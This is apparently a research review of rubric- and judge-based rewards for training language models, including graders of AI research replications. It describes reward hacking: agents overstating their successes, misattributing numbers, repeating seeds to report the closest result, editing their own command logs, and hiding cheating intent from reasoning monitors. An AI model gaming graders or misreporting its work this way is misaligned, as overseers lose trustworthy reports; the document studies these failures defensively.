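| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across all model sizes, dropout raised scores late in training by at most 3 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard, the medical test, and 7 on ResearchQA, the science test. It hardly changed the peak scores, so a developer who can stop at the right time gains little from it. Its main benefit is a smaller loss in score when training stops late. Even with half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, so truncated answers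 may account for some of the 21.5-point fall.

In medicine, removing between 20% and 50% of the criteria did at least as well as removing none, and removing 60% did slightly worse. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because, with 50% dropout, two criteria that express the same requirement both disappear only 25% of the time if removed independently. Removing them together raises this to 50%, and this variant improved the reference score further in both fields and at every model size. The advantage of dropout lasted through two full passes over the data, but each condition had only one training run.

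### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric can also gain new criteria as the policy's behaviour changes. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model runs a search on each question and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. At each training step, the language model reads the policy's latest answers and adds positive criteria, which reward strengths the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria, which penalise bad behaviour such as copying sources word for word to make citations look precise.

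To limit the number of added criteria, the system scores every answer on each criterion and deletes those on which all answers score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only those that vary most. A criterion that half of eight answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5. One that penalises a trick found in only one of the eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, so the system would delete the second criterion first. It would also delete that criterion once the policy stopped using the trick. The policy could then use the trick again until the language model detected it.

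Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but most of this gain didn't depend on changing the rubric. In a separate comparison, removing the changing criteria lowered the score by up to 2 points, and the difference grew during training. The source of the initial criteria also mattered. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on a web search, to 55.6 with criteria written without one, and to 54.8 with one general instruction for all questions.

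These are benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the changing rubrics reduced reward hacking or gave the policy more useful feedback. *Rubric Dropout* also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which the answers' results vary most, the same kind that Shao and colleagues prefer to keep. In the medical run, POW3R's late reference score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, which is a reason for caution. However, POW3R doesn't write new criteria, and writing them may matter more than how a system ranks them. Changing the rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret, because the same score can stand for different standards at different steps.

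### Rubrics repaired before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for a rubric's weaknesses before a policy can exploit them. In their system, RubricArmor, a language model writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion but contains a serious fault. A separate model grades the answer. If the answer gets full marks, the first model checks in a new role that the fault is real and serious, then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the faulty answer loses marks and a final review finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three consecutive rounds bring no change.

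In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a check for that error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the question | 70.1% |
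| Faults described, but no faulty answer written | 71.7% |
| Answers written without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Writing an actual faulty answer therefore helped much more than asking a model to criticise its own rubric. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on the benchmark for which the researchers report it, so the improvement there came mainly from better criteria.

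Accuracy on a test set doesn't reliably predict how well a method works in training, so the training results are more relevant. Yang and colleagues trained three small policies using rubrics for 2,000 questions and evaluated each on five measures. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% with RubricArmor, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method and 15.6% before training. RubricArmor also led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. However, the researchers didn't measure exploitation during training, and GPT-4.1 judged all the trained policies.

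The same language model wrote the rubrics, attacked them, confirmed the faults and reviewed the repairs, so it could miss the same fault in every role. An ensemble has the same weakness when its judges share errors. An attacker from a different model family, or one that had already learned to exploit rubrics, would be a stronger test.

### New labels on the current policy's outputs

Collecting new human judgements during training is the most direct way to correct a judge that has become unreliable on the policy's latest outputs. In the graded example, a sample of 300 outputs from the untrained policy contains 0.3 flawed outputs on average. After training at β = 0.1, 3.6% of outputs are flawed, so a sample of the same size contains about 11. Raters can then find the judge's error in a modest sample, provided they can recognise it.

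*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies a repeated cycle in which the researchers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a reward model on them, optimise the policy against it, and begin again. As in many of these experiments, a much larger reward model provides the labels in place of people.

In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, training a reward model entirely on the policy's own answers made it more accurate on that policy but less accurate on other models. Drawing a quarter of the comparisons from other models restored most of the lost accuracy, with almost no loss of accuracy on the policy. Developers should therefore add new labels to the old ones instead of replacing them, especially since the policy's outputs will change again.

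The amount of labelling needed depends on how small a loss the developer wants to detect. If a judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% between two checkpoints, labelling 300 pairs from each gives a standard error of 3.4 points on the difference, too large to distinguish the fall from chance. With 1,000 pairs per checkpoint, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the fall would usually be detectable. At three minutes per pair, a single rater would need 50 hours for each checkpoint, and the total would be several times as much if raters often disagree. Training also has to wait for the labels or continue with a judge that may be out of date.

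### Detecting exploitation

Monitoring training can reduce the work for human raters, who then check only suspicious outputs. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six automatic detectors. One raises an alarm when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward drops by more than 0.5, and another detects unusual sequences of actions. On 2,156 episodes that three experts had labelled, 78.4% of the combined system's alarms were correct (precision), and it found 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking (recall).

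Precision depends on how common reward hacking is. If it occurs in 20% of the labelled episodes, the published figures imply false alarms on 5.6% of the episodes without hacking. If the same detectors monitored a run in which 2% of episodes involved hacking, 23% of their alarms would be correct. The labelled episodes came from games, simulated robots and similar tasks, where a program can measure the true objective. Some of the detectors need that measurement, which is unavailable when training relies on a learned judge.

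A later version of the paper, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, proposes a test better suited to language models. The test changes an output's form while keeping its content, then checks whether the score changes. For example, if removing the headings and self-praise from an answer lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6 although every fact is still there, a third of the score came from presentation. If this difference grows from one checkpoint to the next, the policy is probably learning to use presentation to raise its score. The later version reports the same precision and recall for this test as the earlier one did for the six detectors, so the figures need independent confirmation. The test can also find only the kinds of exploitation that its changes cover, so removing headings won't reveal an invented fact.

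*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a capability that training on an exploitable reward strengthens before any reward hacking is visible. Across checkpoints, a measure of this capability also tracked misaligned behaviour on other kinds of tasks. The researchers propose it as a possible early-warning signal.

### Protecting the grader

Hiding the rubric from the policy can slow exploitation but can't prevent it over a long training run. Deliberate exploitation becomes harder because the policy can't write its answer to match the exact criteria, but the scores still carry information about those criteria. Wang and colleagues trained policies that usually learned to exploit the hidden bonus without receiving a description of it.

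An agent that runs code may also be able to reach the scoring system. If it could read the expected answers, edit the tests or change the recorded score, the reward would be meaningless even with a perfect judge. The basic protection is to keep the grader and its files on a separate machine, copy the agent's work there after the attempt ends, and run the checks on the copy. As a further protection, one of the detectors by Shihab and colleagues uses checksums to detect changes to the reward and traces system calls to detect unauthorised access to the code that calculates it. Isolation does not stop an agent from misleading the judge with an honest-looking report.

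Developers must also decide whether the grader should see the policy's reasoning, the text that many models write before their answer. This text can reveal that a model intends to cheat, but penalising such statements can remove the evidence without stopping the cheating, a risk that Baker and colleagues described in 2025. Suppose cheating raises the reward by 0.3 and the grader subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The policy then gets a higher reward by cheating without mentioning it than by not cheating. Rewarding reasoning that looks careful creates a similar problem, because the policy can learn to write such reasoning just to get the reward.

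OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its graders do not see the model's reasoning. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as the monitor's findings don't affect the reward. Without the reasoning, the grader needs other evidence of what the model did, such as the code, the commands it ran and their results.

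## Automated graders of research replications and their agreement with experts

An AI agent that replicates a paper produces a folder of code, logs and result files, usually with a written report. The grader has to decide whether the code implements the paper's method, whether the experiment ran, whether the reported numbers came from that run, and whether the result supports the paper's claim.

An attempt can pass some of these checks and fail others. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that translated a statistical analysis from R into Python. The translated program crashed because it used a variable that didn't exist. The agent fixed this by loading a data file with the same name as the variable, but the original analysis used a different file from the same folder. The program then ran without errors, and the numbers it printed really came from that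 run, but the agent reached the wrong conclusion. A grader that checked only whether the code ran would have passed this attempt.

### Grading a report or inspecting the work

A grader that reads only the report has to rely on the agent's own account. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine learning papers and say whether they had succeeded. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, while a separate grader that inspected the logs and outputs counted 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 overstated its successes, claiming 43 when the grader counted 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash understated them, claiming 19 when the grader counted 27. Automated reviewers that read only the finished paper have also accepted papers with fabricated or unsupported claims.

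Inspecting the work is more reliable, but a grader needs both the code and the logs. If a program is a single line that prints "accuracy: 91.3%", the log shows that it ran and produced that number, and the grader has to read the code to see that it never trained a model. The grader also needs the log to catch an agent that wrote a correct program but never ran it.

### A tree of pass/fail criteria

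*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets out an early design for grading replications in detail. An agent receives one of 20 machine learning papers and, without seeing the grading rubric, writes all the code itself, including a script that reproduces the results. When it finishes, the benchmark copies its work to a fresh machine and runs the script there, which separates the results of that run from any numbers the agent left in its files.

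The researchers wrote the rubric for each paper with one of the paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree whose leaves are pass/fail criteria that an expert can check in under 15 minutes. The score of every higher node is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the grade. Together, the 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves of three types. For every leaf, the judge receives the documentation, the script and other files that depend on the leaf's type.

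| Type of leaf | What the judge decides | Sees source code | Sees log | Sees output files | Number of leaves | F1 of o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Whether the code appears to implement a requirement correctly | Yes | No | No | 3,674 | 0.72 |
| Execution | Whether a step happened when the script ran | Yes | Yes | No | 4,076 | 0.82 |
| Result match | Whether the outputs show a particular result from the paper | No | Yes | Yes | 566 | 0.94 |

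The F1 values come from JudgeEval, a test set the researchers built to validate the judge. It contains partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the researchers treated these grades as correct. Across all leaves, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 at $66 per paper, the larger o1 reached 0.84 at $830, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.59 at $8, and random verdicts scored 0.49.

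The judge was best at recognising a matching result and worst at deciding whether the code implements the method. This is a serious weakness, because a matching number is no evidence for the claim if it came from a different method. The judge may also become less reliable at recognising matching results when it is used for training. It doesn't see the source code when it grades the result leaves, so if the script calls a program that writes the paper's number to a file, the judge could accept the file as a result. Running the script on a fresh machine doesn't prevent this, because the program would write the file again. The judge might give no credit for the code, but it grades each leaf separately, so the credit for the result could remain.

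The F1 on single leaves is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the final grade. On a rubric with 400 equally weighted leaves, independent errors on 10% of them would change the grade by only about 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), because most would cancel out. Errors with a common cause don't cancel out. For a large codebase, the judge reads at most the ten files it ranks most relevant, so if it leaves out the same important file each time, it can make the same mistake on dozens of leaves.

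The price matters more in training than in evaluation. For example, a training run of 100 steps, with 16 papers per step and eight rollouts per paper, would need 12,800 grades. At $66 each, these would cost about $845,000. Human experts would cost far more, since Starace and colleagues found that grading one attempt by hand can take tens of hours. Developers have a strong incentive to use a cheaper judge, but the cheapest in this test was not much better than chance.

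Each rubric also took several weeks to write, from the first reading of the paper to final approval. Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were good at explaining papers but couldn't write reliable rubrics from start to finish, even with extensive prompting. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (2026), a meta-evaluation of rubrics for reproducing experiments, examines whether newer models can. This matters because training needs rubrics for far more than 20 papers. A rubric with a wrong requirement would reward the wrong experiment even if the judge applied it perfectly.

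### Claims that don't replicate

PaperBench gives credit for obtaining the paper's result, which makes sense only if the result is correct. In the social and behavioural sciences, many published findings have failed to replicate with new data. A grader that rewards agreement with the paper would penalise an agent for correctly finding that such a claim doesn't hold.

ReplicatorBench avoids this by comparing agents with human replicators. It contains 39 published claims that research teams had already tested on new data, following preregistered plans. Of these claims, 20 met their plan's criteria and 19 did not. The agent extracts the details of the original study, looks for suitable new data, plans and runs the analysis on data the benchmark provides, and decides whether the claim meets the criteria. A language-model judge scores the agent's work at 3,128 checkpoints, most of them by comparing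 the agent's documents with those of human researchers.

To validate the judge, Nguyen and colleagues had three people with research experience score each of 128 checkpoints from the planning, execution and interpretation stages. Krippendorff's alpha among the three raters was 0.591, so even people who follow the same scoring scheme often disagree about the quality of a replication. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.659, and GPT-5's at 0.525. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.403.

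The choice of judge changed the ranking of the agents. The table gives each agent's scores for interpreting the results and the share of the 39 claims on which it reached the same conclusion as the human team.

| Agent's model | Interpretation score from GPT-4o | Interpretation score from GPT-5 | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.5 | 72.1 | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | 77.4 | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.0 | 73.6 | 49% |
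| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 53.4 | 62% |

o3 ranked first when GPT-4o was the judge, but third when GPT-5 was, behind GPT-5 itself and GPT-5-mini. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o for their main results because its judgements agreed better with people's. GPT-4o ranked its own work last, so there is no sign here that it favoured itself.

The last column shows a more basic problem. The judge that agreed better with people gave GPT-5-mini 87 out of 100 for interpretation, but only about half of the agent's conclusions were correct (counting inconclusive answers as wrong). The interpretation score covers more than the overall conclusion, so an agent can score well on the rest and still get the main question wrong. If this score were the training reward, a policy could raise it considerably without getting any better at telling whether a claim replicates.

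### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

RECLAIM tests a single result from each paper. The researchers chose the experiment that needs the fewest resources but still supports the paper's central claim, and recorded the value that the agent must obtain, within a tolerance. For example, one target is 79.42% accuracy on the image dataset EuroSAT. The agent receives the paper and whatever code, data and trained models its authors released.

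The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the logs, outputs and transcript of each run and treats the agent's report as a list of unverified claims. It traces each reported number to the command that produced it and checks that the experiment used the right method, data and scale. If the records are inconclusive, it can write its own program to recalculate a result from the saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. It then gives a score from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a successful reproduction.

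If the grader reports that the agent copied a number from the paper, typed it directly into the code or substituted a different measurement for the target, and marks the violation as severe, a program sets the score to zero regardless of the grader's overall impression. Good work elsewhere then can't make up for an invented result. This rule still depends on the grader detecting the violation.

Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, with one person per run, using the same rubric and without seeing the grader's scores. The grader's F1 on the verdict "reproduced" was 0.82. If the people passed 73 runs, as the grader did, then about 60 runs passed both times, and people failed about 13 of the grader's passes, or nearly one in five. The grader would also have failed about 13 runs that people passed. Because only one person graded each run, it is impossible to tell how many of these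 disagreements were the grader's mistakes and how many would also occur between two people.

The agents in this test weren't trained against the grader, which may be why they rarely copied results outright. A language model sorted the runs by their main outcome or failure and found nine that repeated a number supplied with the authors' code. Another 46 ran the wrong experiment, and 38 measured the wrong released model or file. Copying could become more common if it were the easiest way to earn a reward. Salunkhe and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent can edit the folder containing the log of its own commands and that their system doesn't check for such edits. They instruct the grader to be suspicious, but for training it would be safer to keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

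In 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but the result was outside the tolerance. The researchers didn't reproduce the papers themselves, so they can't tell whether the agent made a subtle error or the result varies with the random seed and the hardware. If results vary with the seed, an agent could also exploit the tolerance by repeating an experiment and reporting only the closest result. If an honest run has a 30% chance of falling within the tolerance, an agent that does this with five seeds succeeds 83% of the time. Every number it reports comes from a real run, so the grader would also have to check how many runs the agent left out.

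### Why the agreement figures aren't comparable

The F1 values of 0.83 and 0.82 measure performance on different tasks, as the table shows, although Salunkhe and colleagues mention the earlier figure for comparison.

| | PaperBench | ReplicatorBench | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Machine learning | Social and behavioural sciences | Machine learning |
| Unit that the judge grades | One rubric leaf | One checkpoint | One whole run |
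| Human grades | All leaves for replications of five papers | Three people on each of 128 checkpoints | One person on each of 396 runs |
| Main judge | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Agreement with people | F1 of 0.83 | Correlation of 0.659 | F1 of 0.82 |
| Expected from random verdicts | 0.49 | 0 | About 0.18 |

The last row shows why equal F1 values can mean different things. On JudgeEval, random verdicts gave an F1 of 0.49. In RECLAIM, the grader passed about 18% of runs. If people passed the same share, random verdicts at that rate would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.18, so an F1 of 0.82 would be much further above chance on RECLAIM than on JudgeEval. But one wrong verdict in RECLAIM misjudges an entire run, while one wrong leaf usually changes a PaperBench grade by a fraction of a percentage point.

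The correlation of 0.659 can't be placed on the same scale, because scores can correlate highly without matching. ReplicatorBench reports an alpha of 0.591 between its human graders, but JudgeEval and RECLAIM give no comparable figure, so it isn't clear how much their judges could improve.

### Partial credit when the central claim fails

Starace and colleagues included rubric leaves for code and execution so that partial credit would make slow progress visible. Most attempts would score zero on a rubric made up only of final results. But an agent can earn a large share of the partial credit without replicating the finding that matters.

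Suppose a paper claims that a new term in the training loss makes a model more accurate than a baseline. The paper tests this on one main dataset and repeats the experiment on three others. Suppose also that the rubric for grading replications has three branches, with weights of 3 for code, 3 for execution and 4 for results. The code branch has ten equally weighted leaves. The execution branch has eight leaves, one for training each of the two methods on each of the four datasets. The results branch has a leaf of weight 1 for matching the baseline's accuracy on all four datasets and a leaf of weight 3 for showing that the new method beats the baseline on the main dataset.

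Agent A writes everything except the new loss term, so both sets of training runs use the baseline. Agent B implements the loss term correctly and confirms the central claim, but covers only two of the four datasets and skips some of the supporting code.

| Branch | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Code (30% of the grade) | 9 of 10 leaves | 6 of 10 leaves |
| Execution (30%) | 8 of 8 leaves | 4 of 8 leaves |
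| Baseline accuracy matches (10%) | Pass | Fail |
| New method beats the baseline (30%) | Fail | Pass |
| Grade | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Agent A gets the higher grade, although it never tested the paper's idea. The judge hasn't necessarily made an obvious mistake. It correctly gave no credit for the missing loss term or the central result. It gave credit for the four runs labelled as the new method because the script ran them and the log recorded them.

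In this example, training would teach a policy to run more experiments rather than find out why the main one failed. Four more execution leaves are worth 0.15 and are nearly certain to pass, while a serious attempt at the central result that succeeds one time in ten is worth 0.03 on average.

One solution is to make the dependencies explicit. If the four runs of the new method count only when the code for that method is correct, agent A's execution score falls by half and its grade drops to 0.52, below agent B's. PaperBench lists requirements in an order that suggests which ones depend on others, but its rubrics don't specify the exact dependencies, which Starace and colleagues propose adding in future work. With strict dependencies, however, a judge that wrongly rejects the one essential piece of code also removes credit for everything that relies on it, and deciding whether code is correct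 was the judge's weakest skill.

Only 566 of the 8,316 individually graded criteria in PaperBench, about 7%, concern matching results. For one paper, 1,815 of 1,963 criteria concern whether a step ran, and 22 concern results. The share of the grade that depends on results may differ from these proportions, because a few result criteria can have large weights. Scores on the code criteria predict the full grade poorly. For o1, the full score had a correlation of 0.48 with the score from a version of the benchmark that grades only code.

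A single pass/fail target avoids easy credit but gives the policy less to learn from. If an agent reproduces a result in 3% of attempts, all eight rollouts fail in 78% of groups, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal because every score is zero. A compromise is to cap the score for partial credit unless the central result is confirmed. With a cap of 0.5, agent A in the example would score 0.5 and agent B would keep its 0.63.

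### Errors that training could amplify

The most common false numbers in AI agents' research papers may be real results attributed to the wrong experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers by nine agents that had attempted open research problems. They compared 256 numbers from 18 submissions with the agents' own result files. Of these numbers, 211 were genuine claims about results, and 53 of those claims lacked support. Six of the 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were in the files but misattributed, as when agents reported the baseline's result for the new method, or one seed's result as the average of three.

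The obvious automatic check, which only looks for each number somewhere in the files, is almost useless because it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims. A policy trained with that check could search its files for the most impressive value and attach it to whichever claim needed support.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested two stricter checks. One is a fixed program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the result files. It repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers to rule out a coincidental match. The other uses Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

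| | Fixed program | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted (of 158) | 49% | 95% |
| Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) | 13% | 36% |

The program is safer for approving numbers, while the language model misses fewer valid ones. Using the program's refusals as a penalty would be a mistake, because an estimated 57% of the claims it did not certify in a separate held-out sample were supported. When both checks accepted a claim, it was supported in 51 of 52 cases.

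Neither figure measures how the checks would perform under training. The program relies on labels in files that the agent writes, so an agent could pass by creating a result file with a clear label and an invented number. It had no reason to do so in this study. Regenerating the files on a separate machine, as PaperBench does, and reading the code that writes them would make faking a result harder.

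A judge can also miss unsupported numbers by checking too few of them. The benchmark's official judge applied an average of about 2.4 criteria per submission on whether numbers could be traced. It found similarly good records on research integrity for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the fixed program could trace only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge examined the headline numbers, which Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reported correctly, but they would need more human labels to confirm this. Training with such a judge would give a policy an incentive to be careful only with the numbers the judge is likely to check.

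Repeating the judgement wouldn't solve this problem. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, and a second judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 were both highly consistent when they regraded the same work, but they often disagreed with each other. Of 30 submissions, the official judge passed six for integrity and the second judge passed 12, and their kappa on individual integrity criteria was only 0.38. The judges also differed in their software and file access, and nobody has checked which was closer to expert opinion. Most of the disagreement was systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors.

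A judge can also err when it converts its findings into a score. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (April 2026) describes scores that do not reflect the judge's own findings and are rounded up. A policy trained on such scores would learn that a fault carries no penalty even when the judge detects it. Calculating the score from the individual findings with a program, as RECLAIM does for severe violations, removes some of the judge's discretion.

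Judges can also rate unsound research as sound, which is the problem *SoundnessBench* (2026) addresses. Suppose an agent implements the method correctly but chooses its settings by looking at the test data. The code runs, the log is genuine and every number comes from the stated experiment, but the accuracy is inflated and doesn't support the claim. A grader that only checks where the numbers came from would pass this attempt. To reject it, the grader has to detect how the agent used the test data and identify why that invalidates the comparison.

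## Training an agent against a replication grader

PaperBench, ReplicatorBench and RECLAIM used their graders only to evaluate agents. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the AI company Inherent, describes an agent, Faraday, that learned from such a grader's scores. The grader scored the trained Faraday above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on most tasks. To find out whether experts would agree with the grader, Inherent ran two studies in which people ranked the agents' work without knowing which agent had done it.

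### The tasks and the judge

Inherent built a set of 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one figure removed and must produce that figure by running the experiment. It has one hour and can use a seventh of a GPU. It may not look up the original paper or use code derived from it. If the full experiment wouldn't fit within the time and computing limits, the agent may run a smaller version, as long as it explains the change. It hands in the figure, a write-up and its code. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning, and the 68 test tasks come from scientific fields such as materials science and weather forecasting.

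Faraday is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. It plans the experiments and interprets the results but delegates all the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The judge is also Codex, running GPT-5.5. It sees the original figure, the agent's code and the transcript of the attempt. It can also rerun the code, whereas the grader that Salunkhe and colleagues used never repeated an experiment. Training against this kind of judge is resource-intensive. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on office tasks, used a judge that only reads the finished files, because a judge that uses tools was too inefficient for reinforcement learning.

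A language model writes a separate rubric for each Replica task, and the agent never sees it. The rubric covers five dimensions: how closely the figure matches the original, whether it supports the paper's claim, whether the code follows the paper's method, how much effort went into the experiment, and whether the agent cheated. For most dimensions, the rubric describes attempts that deserve scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

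One task is to compare two versions of the LSTM, an early neural network for sequences, one with "peephole" connections and one without. Under this rubric, an agent scores 0 for following the method if it trains only one version, and 0.5 if it trains both but leaves out one of the three peephole connections. Agent A in the earlier example, which got the higher grade despite running only the baseline, would therefore score 0.

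The same rubric also shows a weakness of generated criteria. It describes the figure as "expected to show separate curves" and its vertical axis as "plausibly logarithmic", which suggests that the model inferred the figure's appearance from the text. If that inference was wrong, the error would affect every score for that task unless the judge detected the conflict with the original figure. The task descriptions also contained errors. Inherent corrected the captions of 17% of the tasks, but only for the last 24 training steps.

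### Judge noise within groups of rollouts

Training lasted 659 steps and used a version of GRPO with a small KL penalty. Each step used ten tasks with eight rollouts per task. Over the whole run, this came to about 53,000 rollouts, or about 218 attempts at each training task.

If the judge gives the same rollout different scores on repeated grading, some of the score differences within a GRPO group are noise. Inherent measured this noise on 16 groups from steps 430 to 461, scoring every rollout eight times with the rubric judge and eight times with a simpler baseline judge. The baseline judge used the same model, but with one set of instructions for every task, similar to those given to the human raters.

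Let v be the variance of the rollouts' long-run average scores within a group, s² the variance between repeated scores of one rollout, and m the number of scores averaged. The share of the variance that is noise is then

noise share = (s²/m) / (v + s²/m)

The baseline judge needed eight scores per rollout to reach the noise share that the rubric judge reached with three. Its ratio of noise to signal, s²/v, was therefore about 2.7 times as high (8/3). The table illustrates this difference, assuming that noise makes up 40% of the variance in the rubric judge's single scores.

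| Scores averaged | Noise share, rubric judge | Noise share, baseline judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 18% | 37% |
| 8 | 8% | 18% |

For the first 490 steps, the reward was a single score. After that, it was the average of three scores, and the judge also weighted each turn in a rollout by how much it had contributed to the result. Training adjusted the policy more strongly on turns with higher weights. Rescaling the weights kept the size of the overall update the same. For example, if a rollout has turns of 100, 300 and 100 tokens and the judge weights them 1, 2 and 1, the rescaled weights are 0.625, 1.25 and 0.625, which keeps the weighted total at 500 tokens.

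When Inherent removed the judge's turn weights at a late checkpoint, training collapsed after about 50 steps. The judge tended to give more weight to turns in which Faraday delegated work to its coding agent. That may be because good delegation matters, as Inherent believes, but the human studies tested only the ranking of whole rollouts, so they can't confirm it.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), policies trained on continuous scores reached a higher training reward sooner than those trained on scores rounded to fixed levels. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is plausible for random errors but not for errors that the judge repeats, and finding repeated errors requires comparing the judge's scores with human ratings.

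### Agreement with experts on disputed rollouts

In the study comparing the two judges, 19 people made 76 rankings. Each ranking covered six attempts at one task, four from different stages of Faraday's training and one each from Claude and Codex working alone. The raters could examine the paper, the original figure, the code, the write-ups and the transcripts, and had to give reasons for their rankings.

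Six attempts make 15 pairs, so Kendall's tau converts to the average number of pairs that two rankings order the same way. Two random rankings would agree on 7.5 pairs on average.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 12.5 |
| Two runs of the baseline judge | 0.46 | 11.0 |
| Two people | 0.30 | 9.8 |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 8.9 |
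| Baseline judge and a person | 0.15 | 8.6 |

The rubric judge agreed with people on only 0.3 more pairs per ranking than the baseline judge did. Both figures are low partly because of how Inherent chose the tasks. It started with 131 tasks that a machine learning expert could reasonably assess, kept those on which both judges' scores were widely spread, and chose the ten on which the judges disagreed most, taking at most one per paper. When two judges order a pair in opposite ways, a rater has to agree with exactly one of them, so the judges' average accuracy across the disputed pairs is always 50%.

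Choosing disputed tasks is an efficient way to compare two judges, but it makes 0.19 a poor estimate of the rubric judge's agreement with people on ordinary tasks. That agreement is probably higher, and the study doesn't measure it.

The direct comparison of the rubric judge and the baseline judge was inconclusive. Raters sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the disputed pairs, which wasn't significantly different from 50% (p = 0.109). The 76 rankings contain many pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because they cover only 60 different rollouts and a rater's views on one pair are related to their views on the others. Based on the p-value, the result is about as precise as one from 40 independent pairs. That implies a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 77%, so the rubric judge may be much better than the baseline judge or no better at all.

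This study is much stronger evidence that the judge is consistent than that it captures experts' research taste, which Inherent presents the study as validating. If the published values of tau describe single runs and all errors are normally distributed, averaging unlimited runs would raise the rubric judge's agreement with a person only from 0.19 to about 0.21, and the baseline judge's from 0.15 to about 0.19. On these assumptions, nearly all of the rubric judge's disagreement with people repeats from run to run, and much of its small advantage over the baseline judge comes from lower noise.

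The low agreement between people doesn't fully explain the gap either. If each person's ranking combined a shared opinion with independent error, a judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly would have a tau of about 0.47 with each person. This is higher than the 0.30 between two people because only one ranking would contain error. The rubric judge scored well below 0.47, although the choice of disputed tasks accounts for part of the shortfall.

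### Agreement where the judge scored Faraday far ahead

In the second study, 11 people ranked sets of three attempts, one each by Faraday, Claude and Codex. Inherent included only sets in which the rubric judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sets came from 29 tasks, 18 used in training and 11 held out.

| Experts preferred Faraday to | Rankings, out of 41 | Share |
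|---|---|---|
| Claude | 33 | 80% |
| Codex | 36 | 88% |
| Both | 29 | 71% |

If the experts had ranked at random, Faraday would have come first in a third of the rankings. All three results were significantly better than chance. If the rankings are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the last row is about 56% to 82%.

This study tests the scores that matter most for training. A large lead can come from better work or from an error in Faraday's favour, and choosing the largest leads selects for both. If Faraday had mainly learned to exploit the judge, many rollouts in these sets would have inflated scores, and the experts should often have preferred a rival. They usually didn't, which is the best evidence that the judge's high scores reflected real quality. Still, the experts put a rival first in 12 of the 41 rankings, even though the judge had a clear favourite in all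 of them.

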